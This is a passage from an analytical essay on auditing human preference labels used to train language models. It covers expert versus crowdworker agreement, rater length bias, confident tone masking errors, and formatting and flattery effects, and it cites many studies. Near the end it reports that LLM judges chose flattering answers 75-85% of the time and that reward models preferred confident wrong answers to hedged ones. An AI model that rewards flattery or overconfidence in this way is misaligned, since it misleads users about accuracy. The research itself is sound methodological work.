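Crowdworkers can match an expert when the task calls for knowledge that most people have. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, the study of German TikTok comments, an expert relabelled 120 comments without seeing the crowdworkers' labels. The expert agreed with the crowdworkers' majority on 88.3% of the comments, and on 96.3% of those where the crowdworkers were unanimous. With one expert and 120 comments, the overall agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 93%.

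The expert also agreed with individual crowdworkers (an average kappa of 0.65) more than the crowdworkers agreed with each other (0.47). This would happen if each crowdworker sometimes strayed from a common answer in their own way and the expert strayed less. If so, most of the crowdworkers' mistakes were individual errors. However, this comparison wouldn't reveal any bias the expert shared with them.

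The researchers had made the task easier for people without special training by asking first whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement was far lower in an early pilot that asked one overall question, with a kappa of 0.175. Someone who reads German well can answer the two narrower questions, but recognizing bad advice about pancreatic cancer takes medical knowledge that rewording a question can't supply.

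Most of the experts in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) were self-described. Hartmann asked 73 people to decide whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to several people, to nobody in particular, or to one specific person. Crowdworkers who had listed "English language" among their skills were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who hadn't. Seven local students who had done well in linguistics classes scored 80.8%, although English was not their first language.

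It is uncertain whether real expertise helps. There were only seven students, so their lead over the crowdworkers could be due to chance (p = 0.104), and two of them had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which may have given them practice with this question. The finding that claimed expertise doesn't help has better support, but Hartmann suspects that many crowdworkers didn't realize "English language" was supposed to mean linguistics. The result may therefore reflect a vague question on a sign-up form more than exaggerated qualifications.

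### Does ignorance cause individual errors or a shared bias?

Raters who lack domain expertise probably guess when nothing visible separates the answers, as with two proofs of equal length that differ in one symbol. Random guesses cancel out, so developers can fix these errors cheaply by hiring more raters. But when one answer looks better, raters who can't check the content all have the same features to go on, and most will choose that answer. If it is actually the worse one, hiring more raters won't correct the error. A common misconception has the same effect. Many people think of low-fat food as healthy, so many would make the same mistake about diet for pancreatic cancer even if both answers were equally polished.

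Suppose that non-experts choose the better-looking answer 80% of the time, and that this answer is correct in 70% of pairs. A single rater will be right on 62% of pairs (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). A majority vote among many raters will be right on 70%, because it will pick the better-looking answer every time. The other 30% of pairs will stay wrong however many people vote, though an auditor who sees accuracy rise from 62% to 70% might expect more raters to raise it further.

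Hartmann's results suggest that raters made both individual and shared errors. When Hartmann took a vote among the students and the self-declared experts, it was right on 86.2% of items, compared with about 70% for the average voter, so many of the errors were individual. But roughly ten people voted on each item. If each had independently had a 70% chance of being right on every item, the vote would have been right about 95% of the time or more, so the voters must have tended to make errors on the same items. Some of these items involved "everyone" or "no one", which the instructions classed as plural. Many participants treated these words as referring to nobody in particular, and Hartmann later revised the categories, so the majority's answers on those items may have been reasonable.

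A stronger case of shared error comes from Beck and colleagues, who asked crowdworkers to check an AI's greenhouse gas figures. On the table that required knowledge of emissions accounting, only 21% of workers correctly accepted the AI's figure, compared with about 50% if they had guessed. Most workers must have rejected it for the same wrong reason, and a majority vote would almost certainly have been wrong.

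Neither task involved a choice between two answers from a model. For preference annotation, the best test would use questions in code, mathematics or science that have verifiable answers, and pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. If 20 non-experts judged each pair and all of them guessed, five or fewer would choose the correct answer on only about 2% of pairs. A much larger proportion would indicate a shared bias. Researchers could then check whether the wrong answers that most raters chose were longer, tidier or more confident in tone. Having experts judge the same pairs would show how much of the bias their knowledge removes.

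For now, it seems safer to assume that raters share a bias wherever a wrong answer can look better than a right one. Such pairs of answers are probably not rare, because developers often train models to produce answers that raters like.

### Which pairs need an expert

When a test can answer the question, the developer should run it, because thorough automated checks are a better guide to whether a program works than an expert who skims it. The raters who evaluated programs in the study by Wen and colleagues knew Python, but they still misjudged almost half of the trained model's programs. Experts are more useful for questions that tests don't cover, such as whether code is easy to maintain or whether each step of a proof follows.

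In other subjects, whether the developer needs a specialist depends on how the two answers differ. A crowdworker can choose between two replies to the cancer patient's family that give the same correct advice in different tones, but the developer needs a specialist if the replies give opposite advice about fat.

Sorting pairs by how technical the topic sounds can be misleading. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) describes an audit in which two experts rated answers that five chatbots gave in February 2025. The experts judged 49.6% of the answers problematic. The auditors picked questions prone to misinformation, and newer models may do better, so this rate shouldn't be applied to medical answers in general. The answers were strongest on vaccines and cancer, and weaker on nutrition and athletic performance. Raters probably trust their own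 judgement more about diet than about chemotherapy, so they would be less cautious on a topic where the answers were weaker.

For the same reason, a button that lets raters skip a pair is useful but not enough. It helps only those who know they lack the expertise to judge the pair, and the four raters who trusted the claim about salt would have had no reason to press it.

A more reliable approach is to draw about 200 random pairs from each subject and have experts label them without seeing the crowdworkers' labels. Whenever an expert disagrees with the crowdworkers' majority, the expert should write down the deciding fact so that someone else can check it. If there are few such facts, crowdworkers are adequate for that subject. If there are many, the developer can ask experts to judge accuracy and leave style to crowdworkers. MultiPref, for example, divides the judgement into separate questions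 about helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

### How to verify expertise

Published descriptions of datasets often tell an auditor what expertise the raters had, but rarely how they were trained for the task. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing, including many kinds of labelling besides preference annotation. The papers stated the raters' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks, but mentioned training for only 18.7% and language proficiency for 24.0%.

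A test on pairs from the same subject, with known answers, is better evidence of expertise than a degree or a claim on a form. If the test has 30 pairs and the pass mark is 25, about 93% of people who are right 90% of the time will pass, as will about 2% of those who are right 65% of the time. The test should include pairs in which the wrong answer looks better, because a non-expert can do well on the others by choosing the more polished answer.

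The developer should also measure accuracy on pairs that weren't used for selection. Hartmann kept participants who did well enough on a few check items, then took the more accurate half of them, who averaged 78.5%. That figure is probably a little too high, because these people were selected partly for their accuracy in the same study. The selection also kept only two of the seven students, although the students had the highest average of any group.

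Passing a test at the start doesn't guarantee that a rater will keep using their expertise. Mercor, a company that supplies contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers, said in a statement quoted by IBTimes Australia that it hires experts for their "expertise and judgement" and removes those who use AI to complete a task. If a doctor lets a chatbot pick the better answer, her label records the chatbot's choice instead of her medical judgement. Developers should therefore include pairs for which the better answer is already known throughout the project, including some that current chatbots get wrong.

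### When experts disagree

Qualified people who take the task seriously can still give very different labels. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists score 360 model answers to invented mental-health prompts. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and likelihood of harm. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor. The psychiatrists' scores were somewhat further apart on answers about suicidal thoughts (an average of 0.60 points from the mean) than on answers about attention-deficit disorder (0.46).

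In interviews afterwards, the three raters described different priorities. One asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and the third about whether it suited the person's culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical outlooks rather than measurement error.

Interviews alone would be weak support for this, because Wu's experiment showed that people can give sensible reasons even for choices they never made. The scores for how clearly an answer stated the limits of an AI are more convincing. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. The stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while the colleague was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to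 be therapy and suggested professional help.

The evidence for a consistent outlook is less clear on harm. Jafari and colleagues first say that all the scales run from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Later they take the strict psychiatrist's average of 4.73 for severity of harm to mean that this person considered the answers more dangerous. If 5 was the best score, the strict psychiatrist considered them safer than the other two did.

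Low agreement on scores can also overstate disagreement about preferences. If one psychiatrist scores two answers 2 and 3 and another scores them 4 and 5, they disagree about both scores but would choose the same answer. The intraclass correlation counts this constant gap as unreliability, but the gap wouldn't affect a direct comparison of the two answers.

When two experts choose different answers, the developer should ask each of them why. If they differ about a fact, they can check it or ask someone who knows the field better. If they read the instructions differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions and have the affected pairs relabelled. Jafari and colleagues call the dispute over AI reminders irreducible, but a one-sentence rule on whether an answer must include a reminder would settle how to label it, and the psychiatrists could apply that rule without agreeing that it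 was good medicine.

Some disagreements will remain because the experts have different values and the developer has no policy on the matter. The dataset should then keep each expert's label, with a code identifying the expert. Averaging a 4 and a 2 produces a 3, a score that neither expert gave. Asking a third expert to break the tie would only record that expert's own values.

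## Preference for longer answers: individual or shared?

Raters who can't check an answer's content can still see how long it is. In the pasta example, four of the five raters chose the longer answer despite its false claim about salt. Perhaps those four happened to prefer long answers, and another five raters would have split differently. Or perhaps most people prefer them, and almost any group would have given the same label. An auditor can distinguish these possibilities by estimating how much weight each rater gives to length. Researchers have used this method on other features of answers, but nobody seems to have published a result for length.

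### A length weight for each rater

To test for a length preference, the auditor adds the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry model, with a weight that varies by rater:

P(rater i prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + β_i (L_A − L_B))

L is an answer's length in hundreds of words, and β_i is the weight that rater i gives to it. A rater with a weight of 0 ignores length. A rater with a weight of 0.4 treats 100 extra words as worth 0.4 points of quality. If two answers are equally good and one is 100 words longer, this rater chooses the longer one 60% of the time. A rater with a negative weight prefers shorter answers.

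The auditor then splits each weight into two parts:

β_i = β̄ + b_i

The mean weight, β̄, is the shared part. The deviations b_i average zero across raters, and their standard deviation, τ, measures the individual part. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the proportion of raters who lean towards longer answers is Φ(β̄ / τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here are two invented populations of raters:

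| | Shared preference | Divided preference |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weight (β̄) | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation (τ) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| β̄ / τ | 2 | 0.125 |
| Raters who lean towards longer answers | 98% | 55% |
| How often raters choose the longer of two equally good answers (100 words longer) | 60% | 51% |

Raters in the divided population care about length nearly as much as raters in the population with a shared preference, with a typical weight of about 0.3, but some favor longer answers and others favor shorter ones, so their preferences mostly cancel. Suppose the shorter answer is better by 0.3 points and the longer one has 100 extra words. Raters in the population with a shared preference will choose the longer answer about 52% of the time, so a majority vote among enough of them will pick the worse answer. In the divided population, raters will choose the longer answer only about 44%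 of the time, and a majority vote among enough of them will pick the better one.

How well raters' preferences cancel out depends on the number of raters, not the number of labels. If ten raters from the divided population label a whole dataset, their average weight will usually fall between −0.2 and 0.3. The dataset could then show a clear preference for long answers that ten other raters would not have produced, and more labels from the same ten wouldn't help. With 40 raters, about the number who worked on InstructGPT, the range narrows to between −0.07 and 0.17.

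The auditor should also plot the weights, because they may not follow a normal distribution. If a tenth of raters always choose the longer answer and the rest ignore length, the longer of two equally good answers will win 55% of the time, the same as if every rater had a weight of 0.2. The raters who always choose the longer answer might be skimming and using length as a shortcut. The developer could fix the problem by removing them, but removing raters would not help if everyone had the same slight preference.

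### The data the test needs

The dataset has to identify the raters, at least by a code, and contain many pairs from each of them. For pairs of equally good answers that differ by 100 words, the standard error of a rater's estimated weight is about 2/√n, where n is the number of such pairs the rater has judged. With 20 pairs, it is 0.45. Even if every rater had the same true weight of 0.4, nearly one in five would then appear to prefer shorter answers, and the auditor might mistake this noise for a difference in taste.

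With 100 pairs per rater, the standard error falls to 0.2. The variance of the estimated weights is roughly the true variance plus the squared standard error, so the auditor can subtract the latter to estimate the true variance. The variance of the estimates would be about 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 in the population with a shared preference and 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 in the divided one. With 100 raters, an auditor could easily tell these apart. Statisticians usually use a mixed-effects model, which estimates the mean and the spread together.

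Finally, the test needs pairs of answers that differ only in length. In ordinary data, longer answers also tend to cover more points, use more headings, or come from a different model, so a rater who values thoroughness would appear to value length.

PRISM and Community Alignment identify their raters but lack matched pairs. In both datasets, raters label answers to prompts they wrote themselves (*What do Reward Models Memorize?*, 2026). A rater who asks for essay plans will probably seem to give more weight to length than one who asks for capital cities, even if they have the same tastes. PRISM's first-turn answers come from 21 models, so a preference for one model's answers can look like a preference for their length. PRISM does record how strongly a rater prefers an answer, on a 100-point scale. Raters for Community Alignment only pick the best of four answers, so the data don't rank the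 other three.

### How strong is the effect in human labels?

In the experiment that comes closest to isolating length, raters preferred the shorter answer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each question to make it longer without changing anything else, then rewrite the long version to make it shorter. Three crowdworkers from the United States and the United Kingdom compared the two rewrites in each pair. The majority chose the longer answer in 33.7% of pairs, which matches 30 of the 89 pairs that had a clear winner. The reward models in the study chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time. With so few pairs, the true figure for people could be from about 24% to 44%.

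A majority vote among three raters exaggerates small leanings. If every rater had the same chance of choosing the longer answer on every pair, a chance of about 39% would be enough to produce this result.

Bharadwaj and colleagues report 71.9% agreement among raters, which is about what chance would produce. They count a two-to-one vote as two-thirds agreement, so the figure can't fall below 66.7%. Three raters who each tossed a coin would average 75%, or slightly less if they sometimes called a tie. So although the raters leaned towards shorter answers overall, they hardly agreed about individual pairs.

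These results are compatible with two different populations. Every rater may have had a slight preference for the shorter answer, choosing it about 61% of the time, or 61% of raters may always have chosen the shorter answer and the rest always the longer. With three randomly chosen raters per pair, both populations would produce the same pattern of votes. Having each rater judge ten pairs would have made them easy to tell apart, because in the second population each rater would choose the longer answer either every time or never. But the researchers recruited 300 people for 300 judgements, or about one each.

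The answers in each pair may also have differed in more than length. In the published example, the short answer states in about ten words that exercise is good for the heart, muscles and stress. The long one adds jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol, and is written much more stiffly. Raters may have disliked the style more than the length. They also had to justify each choice in detail, which probably made them read more carefully than raters on a commercial project.

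An earlier study, *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite preference when the longer answers contained more information. The researchers had GPT-4 answer the 805 test prompts in AlpacaEval in several styles, and people compared these answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones, which averaged 363 words. In a further comparison, the researchers replaced the ordinary answer with one whose length fell in the same 200-word band as the answer being tested. The study is now dated, since its answers came from a November 2023 model. The table shows the proportion of comparisons each style won with human judges.

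| Style requested | Against an ordinary answer | Against an answer of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% |

Matching the lengths roughly halved each style's distance from an even split. Length, or something correlated with it, therefore seems to have accounted for about half of each style's advantage or disadvantage. It may have accounted for more, because answers in the same length band can still differ by almost 200 words.

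The penalty for being concise was much larger than the reward for being detailed. A single weight on the difference in length can't capture this, because it gives an increase from 50 to 150 words the same effect as an increase from 400 to 500. An auditor could use the logarithm of length instead, or estimate separate weights for short and long answers.

Other recent work finds a modest effect of length. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and gave them four extra features of each answer: its length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal. They report that individual features had only weak effects, although combinations mattered more. This is indirect evidence about people, since it comes from models trained on their labels.

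The effect of length varied across these studies. People preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones, but preferred short answers to padded versions of the same answers. The studies used different questions and raters, so the contrast isn't conclusive, but it suggests that raters mostly reward the content of the extra words.

### The objection that longer answers are better

If longer answers usually contain more useful information, raters who choose them are judging correctly. Hu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of length from that of other qualities by treating an answer's perceived quality as the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measured by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable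 the text is given the prompt.

The researchers tested the idea mainly with GPT-4 as the judge. An answer repeated three times over was much longer but contained no more information, and it lost to the original more often than it won. Answers full of unrelated details also lost. When the researchers asked for more or less detail without otherwise trying to change desirability, the detailed answers beat the ordinary ones, which beat the concise ones. They concluded that length affects preferences mainly through the information it adds.

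The experiments support this conclusion more strongly for GPT-4 than for people. When asked to compare answers about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred one with more than 500 words of reasoning, while people preferred a shorter one. People may therefore stop rewarding extra information sooner than GPT-4 does, particularly on simple questions.

The distinction still helps explain how a preference for information can cause errors. Entropy doesn't measure truth, so the false claim about salt adds to the pasta answer's information mass just as a true sentence would. The claim should lower the answer's desirability, but only a rater who recognizes that it is false will apply that penalty. The other four raters give the answer credit for an extra fact. They would make this mistake even if they didn't like length for its own sake, and they might well reject an answer that merely repeated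 itself.

Some prompts also call for a long answer. Someone who asks for a week of lesson plans needs more than two sentences, but a correction that penalizes length on every prompt would favour the two-sentence answer. This may partly explain a 2025 finding by Bu and others, reported in *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), that existing methods for removing length bias often overcorrect and that the resulting models perform poorly.

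An auditor should therefore estimate the length weight separately for prompts that call for a long answer and prompts that don't. A rater with a weight of 0.5 on lesson plans and 0 on quick questions is responding sensibly to the prompts, but a rater with a weight of 0.5 on both probably favours length for its own sake.

A formal definition makes it clearer what the auditor has to establish. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, call a feature of an answer spurious if knowing it wouldn't change the answer's expected quality, given the prompt and the other features under consideration. For length, the condition is that

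E[true quality | prompt, other features] does not depend on length.

Whether length is informative about quality depends on which other features the auditor records. If the auditor records only tone and formatting, length will probably be informative, since longer answers tend to cover more. If the auditor also records accuracy and how much of the question each answer covers, length may add nothing. Lamparth and colleagues point out that preference labels alone can't resolve this, because they don't reveal true quality. The auditor needs reference labels or pairs in which only the length varies.

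### When the preference is an error

By the factual standard, a preference for length is an error only when it leads raters to a wrong answer. Fein and colleagues apply a similar standard to reward models. They gave the models school mathematics problems with three kinds of answer: a correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184 words), and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). Padding the correct answer should not change how often an unbiased model prefers it to the incorrect one. Some older models favour the padding, and several newer ones penalize it.

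The same design would work for raters, preferably with a padded incorrect answer as well, because choosing a long wrong answer over a short right one is the more worrying mistake. Suppose raters choose the correct answer 85% of the time when both answers are short, but only 70% of the time when the wrong one is padded. Padding would have turned a net 15% of the labels into errors. If accuracy falls by a similar amount for most raters, they share the bias. If it falls by 60 points for a quarter of them and not at all for the rest, the developer can retrain or replace that quarter.

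The instructions set the standard for style, so if they don't mention length, a preference for detail is a matter of taste rather than an error, even if 98% of raters share it. A reward model that learns this preference is learning what the developer asked raters to provide.

Even if raters do prefer longer answers, the developer may not want the model to learn that preference. A rater is paid to read a packing list once, while a camper has to scroll through it while cooking. If users want shorter answers than raters do, the labels accurately record what raters prefer but are a poor guide to what users want. New raters might have the same preference, so the developer should either ask users or add a rule about length to the rating instructions.

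### How much do raters differ?

The closest existing result is in *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which estimated rater-specific weights for many features of answers, but not for length. The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each pair of answers by a few differences, such as whether one answer uses emojis. It learned 32 features per dataset, about four of which applied to a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers tested which features predicted raters' choices.

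In 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment for which raters had explained their choice, the explanation matched at least one of the pair's active features 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The features are only correlated with choices, though, and may not have caused them.

Movva and colleagues then let the weight of each feature vary by rater in Community Alignment, using the same kind of model as the length test. Raters differed most in whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. The standard deviation of the weights was 0.42 for this feature and no more than 0.22 for any other. Most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

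If the weights are normally distributed, these figures imply a mean of about 0.38 in favour of lists. The researchers measured each feature in standard deviations, not the hundreds of words used in the worked cases, but the ratio of mean to spread is still comparable. It is about 0.9, between the ratios for the shared preference (2) and the divided one (0.125). So more than four-fifths of raters can have the same preference even on the feature that divides them most.

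These differences between raters also appeared in conversations that weren't used to estimate them. The researchers estimated a rater's weight for paragraphs from up to 16 conversations, and using it to predict the rater's other choices improved predictions by up to 1.1%. The gain was statistically significant but small, partly because the model adjusted only one feature.

The analysis included length only as a control, with one weight for all raters. The researchers controlled for it because it is a well-known influence on preference labels, and they note that features resembling length emerge when they leave it out. But a single weight assumes that all raters have the same taste for length. If they don't, and if lists and paragraphs tend to differ in length, some of the variation attributed to formatting may be due to length. Letting the weights for length and formatting both vary by rater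 would help separate the two. This would be an easy extension because the code and dataset are public, although the answers in Community Alignment also differ in content.

Some indirect evidence suggests that raters differ about length. Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by apparent cause, and length was the most common. If all raters strongly favoured longer answers, a large difference in length should usually have made them agree. However, raters can disagree even if they all give length and quality the same weights. If one answer is longer and the other is better by enough to offset this, each rater is equally likely to choose either. The samples also contained only disagreements, so they don't show how often a difference in length led raters to the same choice.

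There seems to be no published estimate, for PRISM, MultiPref or any other preference dataset, of how much raters differ in the weight they give to length. Personalized reward models, which learn to predict an individual rater's choices, don't provide one. If such a model predicts better than a single model for all raters, the raters must differ in some way, but most of these models don't show whether the difference is about length, politics or something else.

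A preference that nearly all raters on one project share may be absent or reversed on another. Movva and colleagues compared five datasets and found that some preferences change direction between them. For example, flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF.

### What to do without an estimate

An auditor can measure the average weight raters give to length without knowing how much that weight varies between them, by using altered pairs and collecting a few labels from each of many raters. This average matters most for training, because a reward model trained on everyone's labels will learn roughly that weight however much raters differ.

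The auditor can't tell from the mean weight alone whether nearly every rater prefers longer answers. With a mean of 0.2, 98% of raters would prefer them if the standard deviation were 0.1, but only 69% if it were 0.4 and 60% if it were 0.8. The right remedy depends on how much raters differ. If they hardly differ, the developer will have to change the instructions or the pairs. If they differ a lot, the labels depend heavily on who does the most work, so the developer should recruit more raters and limit how many labels each supplies.

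Measuring how much raters differ in their preference for longer answers would not cost much. If 100 raters each judged 100 pairs in which one answer had been padded, they would supply 10,000 labels. At 45 seconds per pair, the average in Du's study, that is 125 hours of work, or $1,875 at the $15 an hour that Bharadwaj and colleagues paid. The real cost would be higher, because the developer should mix the padded pairs with ordinary ones and spread them over several sessions. Otherwise, raters would soon guess what the test is about.

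## Confident tone, flattery and formatting

How confident or friendly an answer sounds is harder to measure than its length, so researchers have studied these features mostly by having language models rewrite answers in a different style and asking people to judge the results. Raters seem to trust confident answers too readily, and most like lists. They dislike unnecessary jargon, and flattery hardly affects their choices on average.

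### Errors in confident answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested the effect of tone, using models that are now long out of date. Five models summarized news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. For some outputs, the researchers gave the model a hidden instruction to sound authoritative, sound unsure, use technical language, or write as if for a child. The rest had no instruction about style. The researchers collected 7,200 annotations on 1,500 outputs, about 300 of each type.

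Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the outputs for quality, marked their errors, and scored how assertive and complex they were. An instruction about tone might also change how many errors an output contains, so the researchers checked 300 outputs themselves. The table shows how often the crowdworkers and the researchers each found a factual error. It leaves out refusals, which made up 24% of the outputs when the model was told to sound unsure and 3.5% when it had no instruction about tone.

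| Instruction to the model | Outputs with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Outputs with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers judged the authoritative outputs wrong about twice as often as the unsure ones, but the crowdworkers thought the authoritative ones were wrong less than a third as often. The crowdworkers reported 57% as many errors as the researchers did in the unsure outputs, but only 9% as many in the authoritative ones. Technical language had little effect on how many errors the crowdworkers reported.

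Tone probably did hide errors, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The percentages imply that the researchers checked only about 50 to 60 outputs of each type. The crowdworkers' shortfall was 17 percentage points larger for authoritative outputs than for unsure ones, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The researchers also accept that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased.

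Many raters probably missed the same errors when the tone was confident, because the effect remained after the researchers combined several people's judgements. Each error label was the most common answer among about four crowdworkers. If a tenth of raters believed anything that sounded sure and the rest caught every error, the believers would outvote the others on fewer than 1% of errors and tie with them on about 5%, so the combined labels would hardly change with tone. The labels changed more than that, so tone must have swayed a large proportion of the raters.

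The authoritative tone may not have swayed every crowdworker, because voting exaggerates its effect. If the crowdworkers judged independently and never flagged an error that wasn't there, each of them caught about 55% of the errors in unsure outputs and 19% in authoritative ones. The results also don't show how much raters differed. Each person could take part up to 200 times, so a few people may have supplied many of the labels.

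Inattention is an unlikely explanation. In an earlier experiment for the same paper, crowdworkers recruited in a similar way passed more than 97% of the attention checks, in which one of the two outputs answered a different prompt, so most of them were evidently reading the outputs. Their instructions were to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay rates imply that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of outputs, and they had to check each output for seven kinds of error. In that time they could look up very little, and had to judge most claims by how they sounded.

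The attention checks also led the researchers to suspect that first impressions influence judgements of fact. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in outputs that answered the wrong prompt, although they were told to judge the facts regardless of the prompt. A confident tone may instead have given a good impression that made the facts seem right.

Crowdworkers also gave higher quality scores to outputs that seemed more assertive (a correlation of 0.68) or more complex (0.53). These correlations don't establish that tone raised the scores. People may describe an answer as assertive because it is good, especially since the form asked how "assertive and persuasive" it was. The hidden instructions also changed the content of the answers. In one published example, a model instructed to sound unsure wrote that it knew little about making sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead.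 A rater who gave that answer a low score may have been penalizing its content rather than its tone. The comparison with the researchers' own error labels is therefore better evidence of bias than these correlations.

### Expressions of doubt

More recent work has isolated the effect of a single phrase, but with reward models as the judges. Fein and colleagues took questions with known answers and compared a direct answer ("The answer is...") with the same answer after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that a reward model that is capable of judging a question should score the four possible versions in this order:

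r(correct) ≥ r(correct but hedged) ≥ r(wrong but hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

The five reward models tested all tended to prefer a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. The models may have learned this from raters who penalize hedging, but a reward model can also acquire a preference that its raters don't have, so this is only indirect evidence about raters.

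An auditor could run the same test on raters. For the pasta question, the auditor could write a second version of answer B, which says that salt might restore the boiling point but that the cook should check. If raters choose this version less often than the original, some of the original's votes were due to its confident tone rather than its content.

Raters sometimes have good reason to prefer a direct answer. If both versions are correct, the direct one is more useful. If the rater doesn't know the answer, confidence is a reasonable clue from an author who is usually right when they sound sure, but a poor one from a language model that sounds equally sure of everything. By the factual standard, a rater makes an error by choosing a confident wrong answer over a hedged right one.

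Tone and length are also hard to separate. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter but overconfident, and it answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. The same training without the penalty had no such effect. An auditor who shortens answers to test for a length preference should therefore check that the shorter versions don't also sound more confident, for instance because the rewriting removed a "probably".

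### Lists, jargon and flattery

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four other features by having GPT-4o rewrite answers, as they had for length. It added structure by turning a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a numbered list, and jargon by replacing "healthy blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis". It added flattery by praising the user's insight and echoing their opinion. Every question in the flattery test expressed a view, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"

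The table gives the proportion of pairs in which people and reward models preferred the version with the added feature.

| Added feature | Human majority | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Structure, such as lists | About 90% | 89.5% |
| Flattery | About 50% | Slightly lower |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Much lower than the reward models | About 61% |

The result for vagueness says little about ordinary raters. The questions required some knowledge of language processing, so the researchers judged the pairs themselves.

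Most raters probably shared the preferences for structure and against jargon, since both were strong. If every rater had the same chance of choosing the altered version, that chance would be about 80% for structure and 30% for jargon. Almost everyone judged a different pair, so a few people with unusual tastes could not have produced these results.

The even split on flattery is harder to interpret, because it might mean that raters don't care about flattery, or that half of them like it and half find it grating. As with length, agreement between raters (74.1%) was about what chance would produce, and each person judged too few pairs to show which explanation is right. Only 85 pairs had a clear winner, so the true average could also be anywhere from about 39% to 61%.

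The structure result is slightly in doubt because the prompt given in the paper's appendix for removing structure is an instruction to GPT-4o to remove agreeable language. This is probably a copying mistake, since the published example contrasts a list with a plain sentence. If GPT-4o had received that prompt, many pairs would have contained two lists, and people could hardly have preferred one of them so consistently.

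The rewrites were meant to keep the content the same, so choosing either version wasn't a factual error. The experiment measures taste, and a preference for lists is an error only if raters were told to prefer something else. That preference can still cause errors in other pairs. For example, the bad advice about pancreatic cancer came with a shopping list and a weekly menu, so a rater who likes that layout has one more reason to choose the bad advice.

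People rejected jargon when Bharadwaj's pairs offered the same content in plainer or harder words. Hosking and colleagues found, by contrast, that people gave more complex outputs higher scores, but raters may have rewarded these outputs for their content. Hosking's models wrote each output afresh, and the researchers found somewhat fewer factual errors in the technical outputs than in the simple ones (18.6% against 25.0%, in small samples).

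### Biases that models add

A reward model's preferences can be a poor guide to the preferences of the people who trained it. The four reward models in the table were all trained on the same collection of datasets. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from this collection and treated the labels as human preferences. The labels favored the structured answer in 65.5% of pairs where only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one contained it.

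So jargon had a slight advantage in the training data, even though people rejected it when nothing else differed. In ordinary answers, jargon probably tends to accompany detail or expertise, and raters choose answers for those qualities. The labels don't record why an answer won, so a reward model can learn to reward the jargon too. An auditor who finds that a reward model doesn't penalize jargon therefore can't conclude that raters like it.

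For structure, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 13% of pairs. For flattery, they disagreed on 40.6%, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses, so they had apparently learned little about which flattering answers people prefer. The researchers' statement that the models mirrored human tendencies on flattery is true only of the average.

LLM judges differed more from people. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded, chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time. If a developer replaces raters with such a judge, or if raters secretly ask a chatbot to choose, the dataset can end up with a strong preference for flattery that didn't come from people. An auditor who finds this preference should check where the labels came from before blaming the raters.

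### Agreement with the user's views

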